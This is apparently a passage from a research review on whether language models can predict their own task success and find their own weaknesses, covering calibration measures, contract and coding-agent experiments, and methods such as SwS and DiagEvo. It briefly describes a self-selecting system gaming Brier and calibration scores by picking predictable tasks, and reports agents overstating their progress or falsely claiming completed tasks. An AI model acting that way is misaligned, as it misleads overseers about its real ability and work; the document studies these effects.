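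Much of what language models do is not a choice between two options, and the M-ratio does not work for such tasks. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that open-ended questions involve no separate two-way decision from which to calculate d′. Researchers who apply the method anyway calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1. Cacioli published such ratios in an earlier version of the paper and has since withdrawn them, but Liu and colleagues' survey still relies on them. His replacement, adapted from Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023), is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. This share would be 0 for assessor A and 1 for assessor B.

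Cacioli had to correct the grading as well. His automatic marker had rejected many correct answers that appeared in longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral's model fell from first to third of four on the new measure. Every score in this section depends on accurate marking, so a marking error can look like a failure of self-knowledge.

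A system choosing what to practice can use AUROC to measure how well its estimates separate the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong, whether that comes from good self-assessment or from skill at the task. The M-ratio adjusts for skill, so it shows whether better self-assessment could improve the separation or whether the system would first have to get better at the task.

### When the system picks the tasks

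Even a perfectly honest assessor has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on a task whose true success chance is p, which is the term that remained in the honesty calculation. This score is 0.25 for a task at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The penalty comes from the unpredictability of the task, so an assessor can avoid it only by working on different tasks.

A system that chooses its own tasks can improve its Brier score by choosing tasks with predictable outcomes. Suppose one system succeeds on 50% of its tasks and accurately reports a 50% chance of success on each. Another sticks to tasks it completes 95% of the time and always reports 100%. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the second, though overconfident, has a better (lower) score of 0.05. A system can also score well by choosing tasks it always fails and predicting failure. This can happen without the system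 trying to cheat. If developers keep whichever version has the best Brier score, they will tend to favour versions that choose predictable tasks. Those tasks make a poor curriculum, because systems often learn most from tasks they complete about half the time.

The same trick works on expected calibration error (ECE). A system that always reports 100% confidence gets an ECE of 0.05 on a set of tasks where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 0.50 on a set where it succeeds 50% of the time.

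AUROC has the same loophole, because it also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the mathematics assistant gave an estimate of 90% for each of its 100 algebra problems and 80% for each of its 100 geometry problems. Within either subject, its AUROC would be 0.5, since all the estimates are tied. Across both subjects, with 91 algebra and 48 geometry answers correct, it would be 0.75. The higher score would reflect only the difference in difficulty between the subjects, and the estimates still wouldn't single out the circle problems. A system that chose trivial tasks for one half of its test and impossible tasks for the other could reach an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0 by giving 100% to every trivial task and 0% to every impossible one.

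To compare two systems fairly, or one system before and after training, a tester has to score their estimates on the same tasks, and the systems must not have helped choose those tasks. It also helps to report results separately for each subject and level of difficulty, because a system can score well on the whole set while only guessing within each subject and level.

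## How accurately language models predict their own success

In most published tests, language models overestimate their chances of success. Their estimates usually rank tasks better than chance, though often only slightly. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published the widest comparison of models on a fixed set of tasks, with three experiments on models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Estimates before a task

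The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in a single attempt. In the prompt, the researchers warned the model that a later failure would have very serious consequences and told it to think carefully. They then had it attempt the task separately.

The test covered three model families: Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, though most Claude models still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no such improvement with capability.

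### Why declining more work paid

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. Code that passed the tests earned $1, and code that failed lost $1. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half of all contracts were unsolvable. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would break even on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract.

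Each model had access to its earlier contracts, code, results and profit, and the prompt included an instruction to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC.

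This is possible because profit depends on which contracts a model accepts as well as on how well it ranks them:

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

In a hypothetical example, a model is offered 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable contracts, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. Of the 50 contracts it rates most likely to succeed, 35 are solvable. If it accepts all 100 contracts, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, it gains $35 and loses $15, ending up $20 ahead. Its ranking is the same in both cases, but it doesn't use the ranking when it accepts everything. Declining 50 contracts at random would not help on average, since the remaining half would contain about 25 of each kind.

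Small drops in confidence led to large drops in acceptance because the models were risk-averse. Nearly all their decisions fitted a simple rule, which was to accept a contract if the estimate was above some cut-off c. At the cut-off, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, and u(w) is the value the model places on that profit, as inferred from its choices. If every dollar counts the same, the cut-off c is 50%. A cut-off of 80% would mean that losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. With that cut-off, if most of a model's estimates were just above 80%, lowering them all by five points would make it decline most of its contracts. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the estimates, and that the estimates were the problem.

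This kind of improvement does little to help a system choose what to practise, because lowering all the estimates leaves the tasks in the same order. The experiment also required little self-knowledge. All the models had solved the solvable tasks and failed the unsolvable ones, so a model could have predicted its own success from a general sense of difficulty.

### Estimates during and after longer tasks

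The third experiment used 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the researchers could not run one of them. In each problem, an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its fix.

For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below where it had started, because their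 confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve but slowly caught up on the others. Several recovered some of the lost AUROC when asked to reflect on the finished fix.

Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. A separate agent on the same base model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished fix. This agent could read files but not edit them or run tests. The researchers also tested a version instructed to look for bugs before estimating.

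| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
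| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models were overconfident more often than underconfident. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed fixes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful fixes were below 30%. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

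Seeing the finished fix seemed to make the ranking slightly worse for all three models, but the study was too small to establish this. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. Most of these intervals include 0.5, so the data are compatible with no ability to tell successes from failures. Gemini solved only 22 problems, which leaves few successes to compare. The overconfidence is much better established, because the models' estimates exceeded their results by 34 points or more.

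The estimates fell as the work went on, but they fell about equally for successes and failures. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the problems it solved (46 points) than on those it didn't (38 points). A developer who stopped every run that had a low estimate would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed.

This decline is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models, but the two studies used different models and problems. Barkan and colleagues also had an agent rate its own work in progress, whereas in the later study a second agent read a record of the first agent's half-finished attempt, which may simply have looked unfinished.

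Models favouring their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a small check on 25 problems, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's fixes higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Average estimates exceeded actual success rates in every pairing of a rating model with a model that wrote the fixes.

### Models tested in the second half of 2026

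Newer models are better at ranking their chances of success in some tests, but they are still overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated person in 100 household tasks, such as washing their face and then eating bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or knocked an object out of the person's hand without notifying the model. At each step, the model reported which of the task's requirements it had met and predicted which it would have met by the end. It also stated how confident it was that each of these answers was exactly right.

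Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success, then gradually lowered their forecasts towards the true result as they worked. All eight models' estimates were more accurate after the tasks than before, but still too high. Their confidence rose along with their accuracy, and the calibration error of the final reports was between 0.09 and 0.35.

The AUROC for forecasts made in advance ranged from 0.72 for Gemini to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, well above the figures for coding agents earlier in the year. Some of that difference probably arose because the tasks varied widely in difficulty, from a single gesture to errands with several stages.

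The models had more trouble judging their progress. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. One model ate an eggplant and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress on eating the bread. Yang and colleagues found that a false report of progress usually made a model more confident in its forecast of the final outcome. Such errors could explain how an agent becomes more confident of success while it is failing, as the Sonnet models did in 2025.

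Overconfidence was largest where a model chose its own tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. They later removed 13 that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false form. For the other 87, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It settled nine, with computer-checked proofs, in a campaign that ran until 1 September.

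The model solved nine of the 87 open problems, but its estimates were poor as probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The estimates had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC is uncertain because there were so few successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems were closely related.

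The way the model chose its problems probably added to the gap. Noisy estimates are too high for some tasks and too low for others, so choosing the tasks with the highest estimates favors those the model overestimated. A system that chooses tasks this way will tend to do worse on them than it predicted, even if its estimates are right on average across all the tasks it considered.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested ordinary question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90–100% for almost all its answers. On one set of 123 such answers, its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

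Developers publish less than outside researchers do on how well models predict their own success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section on honesty and hallucination but none on predicting success at tasks. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. This resembles the contract experiment in reverse, with a lower cut-off for answering and no clear improvement in telling good answers from bad.

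### Where the findings conflict

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that a large model, GLM-5.2, was better calibrated than two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. They asked the models to estimate their own success on 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the models were overconfident by 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively.

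The models' success rates account for much of the difference in their overconfidence. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the first set, Tmax-9B 55% and Qwen3.5-9B 42%. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The three models therefore predicted similar results, and the large model, GLM-5.2, came closest to them. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

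Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on command-line work. On the easier set, this training raised the model's success rate by 13 points, but its average predicted success rate fell by about three points. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a model's estimates may not follow its ability as it learns.

In other results, the larger model was not more accurate. Barkan and colleagues found their trend within the Claude family but not in GPT or Llama. In the household tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed more tasks and judged both their progress and the final outcome more accurately than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the higher-tier models in their families. Skill at the particular task may matter more than size or general capability.

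On the software problems, models that reason before acting assessed themselves no better than the others, and sometimes worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. However, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, improved calibration by having a model analyze its uncertainty in writing after it had answered. The subject of the reasoning may explain the difference, since a long argument for an answer can make it look more certain, while an analysis of what might be wrong with it can make it look less certain.

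In the contract experiment, only some models learned from their failures, and all the models still predicted more than 50% success at the end. This could still be rational, because by the ninth contract a model had seen at most eight results, and none for contracts it had declined. A learner that first predicted 80% success, and gave that belief the weight of ten earlier tasks, would lower its prediction only to 67% after four successes and four failures. GPT-4.1's predictions, however, barely changed. Xiao and colleagues had more success with graded examples chosen for their similarity to the question, so the relevance of the experience may matter as much as its amount.

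Cash and colleagues tested people and models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. Barkan and colleagues report that the models generally predicted their results about as well as the people did, or better. Liu and colleagues add that some models did better than people at judging their forecasts of American football games, but warn that such experiments often have fewer than 50 examples. People's one clear advantage was that they adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, which the models struggled to do. Nobody has run the same comparison on the long coding tasks, where it would be expensive, so it is not known whether human programmers would be any less overconfident on them.

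### What makes the estimates better

Rescaling is the easiest remedy. Yang and colleagues fitted a Platt-style correction for each model and each kind of report, and tested it on tasks they had not used for fitting. It lowered the calibration error in every case, though rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the predictions.

Telling a reviewing model to look for bugs can make its predictions more accurate, but it costs more. In one of the problems that Kaddour and colleagues used, a new identifier had to appear in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later step would still leave the field out of the results and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. Across all the problems, this instruction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from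 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the reviewer's estimates about equally on good fixes (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), without helping it tell them apart. Platt scaling, which had cut the ordinary reviews' error to 0.01, worked far better and needed no second review. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad fixes than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This pattern would be expected if the instruction had improved the models' judgment, but neither difference was statistically significant.

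A third approach is to train the model to give good estimates. Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. They then added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for being right:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

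The second term is zero only when the model reports its true chance of being right. The first term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer. The Brier penalty alone would not give it that reason, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would have no penalty.

Some honest scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly would have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted reward works with any honest rule whose penalty is limited. Like the Brier score, their reward would favour easy questions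 if the system chose its own questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always work out the answer. They then compared the trained model with the original and with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers.

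| | Untrained | Ordinary reward | With calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training reduced the calibration error on familiar questions, because the model was right more often, but increased it on unfamiliar ones. The model's stated confidence identified its mistakes no better than chance. Adding the calibration term improved both measures while barely reducing accuracy. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

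The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the calibration term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right.

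*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. At every step, the agent, built on the same small model, stated its chance of eventually succeeding. During training, each estimate was scored against the final result. On recorded attempts in three text-based environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

The step number and the length of the output explain part of that improvement. A formula that used only these two reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, which beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

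In live training on simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded as often as before. The gain in AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.05 to 0.10. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, which it could tell from the first step. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Knowing which tasks it is likely to fail is enough for an agent to choose what to practise, but to decide whether to abandon an attempt, it needs to distinguish between attempts at the same task.

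## Telling a weakness from a failure

A system can know which tasks it will probably fail without knowing why, and the reason determines whether practice would help. Suppose the mathematics assistant gets a circle problem wrong. It may have slipped on something it can usually do, or it may lack a method that most circle problems need. The problem may require something that practice can't teach, or the answer key may be wrong. If the assistant has never attempted a probability problem, it has no wrong answers there to learn from.

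### What a wrong answer can mean

A single wrong answer is little evidence of a weakness, because a system that solves 70% of circle problems still gets 30% wrong, sometimes only because of a copying error. Repeating the same problem shows whether the failure is consistent, but a model can fail one problem every time because of its odd wording, so identifying a weakness requires different problems. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, therefore describes testing each of 183 narrow abilities with several differently worded questions.

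*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test to decide when a low score counts as a weakness. A language model labels every question in a benchmark with the ability it requires, and a program sorts the labels into a tree, from broad abilities to narrow ones. A binomial test then gives the probability that a model would score as low as it did on an ability if its true success rate were at a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a model with that success rate would solve four or fewer of 10 circle problems 17% of the time by bad luck. It would solve 16 or fewer of 40, also 40%, only 0.8% of the time, so only the larger sample is good evidence of a weakness.

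The label also has to be narrow enough. GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry, and a single mathematics score would hide the difference. The method reports a branch of the tree as a weakness only if all its larger sub-branches also fall below the threshold, so if a model is good at arithmetic and bad at abstract algebra, it searches the sub-branches of "algebra". But Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, so a large tree can contain branches that look weak by chance.

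Grouping failures by topic is sometimes wrong, since the same mistake can occur in several topics. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by the question together with a description of the error. It then compares borderline failures in each group with the most similar questions that the model got right, to find where the weakness ends. Between 32% and 51% of the failures collected from five models fitted no group. Some were probably isolated failures, and others may have been the first examples of a weakness that the search had barely reached.

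Practice can't fix every repeated failure. DeepSeek-V3's wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday, for example, came from a missing fact, which practice on other people's birthdays would not have supplied. A task can also be learnable in principle but too hard for now. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

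If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, there are no differences between attempts for the model to learn from. The same problem may become useful after the model has learned something easier, so a run of failures is not enough to tell whether a task is impossible or just too hard for now.

A model can also score low because the problem is faulty. *SwS* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) shows a problem that a language model wrote about a triangle ABC in which D is the midpoint of BC and BD is 3 longer than DC. No such triangle exists, because a midpoint makes the two lengths equal. The answer key still gave 15/2 for the length of AD, so a model that correctly replied "no such triangle" would get no reward. The model being trained scored 0%, which by score alone would make this its worst geometry problem.

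### Finding weaknesses with an answer key

SwS, short for "self-aware weakness-driven problem synthesis", is a method for turning repeated failures into new practice problems. It has six steps.

1. The model trains for 200 steps on problems with known answers, making eight attempts at a problem each time. A program records its accuracy on every problem in each epoch, or pass through the set.
2. The program flags a problem if accuracy stays below 50% in every epoch and trends downward.
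3. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, lists the concepts behind each flagged problem. The program recombines concepts within a topic, favouring those that often occur together.
4. The program divides the budget for new problems among topics according to their failure rates.
5. Llama writes the problems, and Llama and Qwen2.5-72B rate their quality. Another model answers each problem several times. The problem survives only if at least half of those answers agree, and the agreed answer becomes the key.
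6. The model being trained attempts the survivors, and the program keeps those it solves 25% to 75% of the time. The model then trains for another 600 steps on the old and new problems together.

The second step would flag a problem on which accuracy fell from 40% to 30% to 20%. It would ignore one that rose from 10% to 25% to 45%, because ordinary training is already working, and one that fell from 60% to 30%, because the model once solved it more than half the time. Liang and colleagues say the rule covers problems the model consistently fails. Taken literally, though, their formula would miss a problem that stayed at 0% in every epoch, because its accuracy never falls.

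The preliminary training matters because an untrained model fails many problems that it masters after a little reinforcement learning. After that training, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model had 915 flagged problems out of about 12,000.

Liang and colleagues call these flagged problems weaknesses, though each is only a single problem. The program generalizes to kinds of task by grouping the problems by topic and concept, and this step can go wrong. For example, one flagged problem concerned two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane. Llama used its concepts to write a new problem about two tangents to a circle, which needs no three-dimensional geometry. Practice on the new problem might help with triangles but would not exercise the three-dimensional part of the original.

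The budget formula is

new problems for a topic = total budget × (topic's failure rate / sum of all topics' failure rates)

Suppose the budget is 30,000 new problems, and the program has flagged 4% of the original algebra problems, 12% of the geometry problems and 8% of the probability problems. The rates add up to 24%, so algebra gets 4/24 of the budget, or 5,000 problems. Geometry gets 15,000 and probability 10,000. The number of original problems in each topic doesn't affect the split. If there were 5,000 in algebra and 1,000 in geometry, the program would have flagged 200 in algebra and only 120 in geometry, but geometry would still get three times as many new problems. The formula also doesn't account for how quickly the model could improve in each topic.

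The 25–75% filter removes items like the contradictory triangle, and many wrong answer keys, because the model being trained rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key. Liang and colleagues checked this on 500 problems with known answers, using a small mathematics model to supply the key. When that model answered each problem once, it was right 80.6% of the time. On the 407 problems that passed both the agreement test and the 25% minimum, the majority answer was right 97.5% of the time. But the filter also removes sound problems that the model being trained can't solve yet, so that model gets little practice at full difficulty on its severe weaknesses.

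Liang and colleagues compared SwS with training for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The scores are averages over eight mathematics tests. Two of these, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, have only 30 problems each, so scores from a single run are noisy. The last column replaces the single-run AIME scores with the published averages over 32 runs.

| Qwen2.5 model | Continued ordinary training | SwS | Gain | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 runs |
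|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Much of the 32B model's headline gain comes from one lucky comparison on AIME 2025. In single runs, the model scored 6.7% with ordinary training and 40.0% with SwS, but over 32 runs it scored 24.6% and 31.8%. SwS still produced a gain at every model size.

The gains don't all come from targeting, because the SwS models also trained on 40,000 problems that the comparison models didn't. Liang and colleagues tested targeting more directly by adding 40,000 existing problems to the 7B model's training set, chosen either for their similarity to its failures or at random. The targeted set gave better results. The model soon solved most of the random problems every time, and after that it learned nothing more from them.

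This is only partly self-assessment. The model makes the mistakes, but the answer key identifies them, and stronger models write, rate and answer the new problems. When a 14B model did all of that work itself, it gained 1.2 points over ordinary training, or 0.4 using the 32-run AIME scores. It rated its own problems more generously than the outside models had rated theirs, and it solved nearly half of its own problems on every attempt.

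### Naming the cause of an error

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, published in September, describe a system called DiagEvo that needs no answer key for its training questions. It uses self-play, in which a "challenger" model writes mathematics questions and a "solver" learns to answer them. The solver answers each question 12 times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. DiagEvo keeps a question only if

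25% ≤ p₁ ≤ 75% and p₁ ≥ 1.6 × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common answers. Suppose the 12 answers split 6–5–1. The leading answer has 50%, which is in range, but one changed vote could tie the two leaders, so DiagEvo drops the question. A 6–3–3 split passes. For each question it keeps, DiagEvo saves one solution that reached the pseudo-label.

The solver then trains on these questions, making eight new attempts at each. When an attempt's answer differs from the pseudo-label, a separate model, the diagnostician, compares the attempt with the saved solution and looks for the earliest step where their reasoning differs. It describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the question's numbers. It is instructed to report a trivial arithmetic or copying slip as such and not to invent a missing skill.

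One question was to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts correctly derived the candidates 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3. Only the saved solution included the check that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the second candidate. The diagnostician recorded the cause as not checking solutions against the original restrictions.

DiagEvo stores a new cause as Active and groups it with others that involve the same skill. If the cause is already in the memory, its count goes up by one. The counts determine what the challenger writes next. Let z be the current count of failures from Active causes, divided by the count after the first round. Then

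share of free questions = 1 / (1 + z/0.5)

The challenger writes free questions without seeing the memory and aims the rest at Active causes. If the failure count is the same as after the first round, a third of the questions are free. If the count has dropped to a quarter of that, two-thirds are free. An Active cause with 30 recorded failures gets three times as many targeted questions as one with 10.

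A cause becomes Mastered when the solver's self-consistency on questions about it averages at least 70%. DiagEvo then resets its count to zero and stops direct practice, but can still combine the cause with an Active one in a new question. If the solver fails in the same way again, the cause goes back to Active. For the unchecked solutions, self-consistency rose from 48.2% to 65.6% and then to 75.0%. The solver first added both candidate solutions of √(x + 6) = x (3 and −2) to get 1. Later it tested them, rejected −2 and answered 3.

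This resembles Meta-AQUA's way of diagnosing its own reasoning, but adds a test of whether the repair worked. However, the test measures only whether the solver mostly gives the same answer, which is what "mastered" means here. Nobody has verified that the answer is right, so the filter can't catch an error that most attempts share. If most of the solver's attempts at the logarithm question had skipped the check, the pseudo-label would have been wrong. The diagnostician would then have compared a correct "failure" with an incorrect model solution, and might have recorded the check itself as the mistake.

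DiagEvo raised Qwen3-8B's average over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 50.0% to 57.4%. R-Zero, an earlier self-play method without diagnosis, reached 53.8%, and DARC, which also draws on outside documents, reached 56.3%. Wei and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the average on the five mathematics tests.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
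| Full system | 72.3% |
| No comparison with the second most common answer | 70.9% |
| No combining of Active and Mastered causes | 70.8% |
| Every cause stays Active | 70.1% |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1% |
| Free questions only | 69.5% |
| Challenger not trained | 68.5% |

Diagnosis and targeted questions together therefore added about 2.8 points over free questions alone. Using only targeted questions lowered the score by 2.2 points, which suggests that the solver also needed questions not aimed at a known fault. The experiments don't test whether the recorded causes were the true ones. A vague hint about the right area of mathematics might have produced part of the gain.

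DiagEvo also relies on outside help. Its diagnostician is a separate model that the training never changes, though replacing the 4B diagnostician with a 235B one raised the overall score only from 57.4% to 58.2%. Wei and colleagues also used 600 questions with known answers to tune the settings and choose which version of the solver to keep. The choice of version mattered because the mathematics average peaked in round 5 and had fallen to 71.4% by round 7.

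### Looking for blind spots

SwS and DiagEvo both start from recorded failures, so neither can target a kind of task that the system has never tried. DiagEvo's free questions help somewhat. Its memory grew from 151 causes to 244 over five rounds, but all of them came from mathematics questions that the challenger happened to write. A weakness can also go unrecorded if the marker passes the system's wrong answers.

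Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure what share of a model's weaknesses a method has found without already knowing them all. They tested coverage on invented results in which they had planted the weaknesses themselves.

One response is to have a model invent tasks well outside the existing tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that invents tasks the scientist and the model it tests the subject, though the same model can fill both roles. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a short program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring rule. If code can't score the answers, a language model judges them. The scientist revises the task after getting the subject's results. Another check discards the task if it is too similar to its five nearest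 neighbours in the archive. The subject makes five attempts, and the pass mark is 60%.

GPT-4o probed itself for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new kinds of task, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, for about $450. Around 20% of its proposals were still new at the end. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking mostly agreed with human marking, but it passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and it was less reliable on very difficult tasks. When it passes a wrong answer, the archive may record a weakness as something the model can do.

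Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight show how much a model's score depends on the test items. In a supposed failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog". After the second instruction the sentence contains "Dog" but not "dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer. In a supposed success, GPT-4o described a solid from three views. The front view was 7 units tall, with a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle, but the side view was only 5 units tall, so no solid fits both. The scientist's prompt does include a warning that an earlier task may have failed because it was badly built, but the score doesn't show whether the task or the model was at fault.

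A model that tests itself is also limited by the range of tasks it generates. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the model that generates the tasks, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 clusters, compared with 25 clusters when GPT-4o tested itself. Many of the tasks were in areas that GPT-4o had not explored. One was to create a cipher using colour words, but GPT-4o used animal names. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists to cover more areas.

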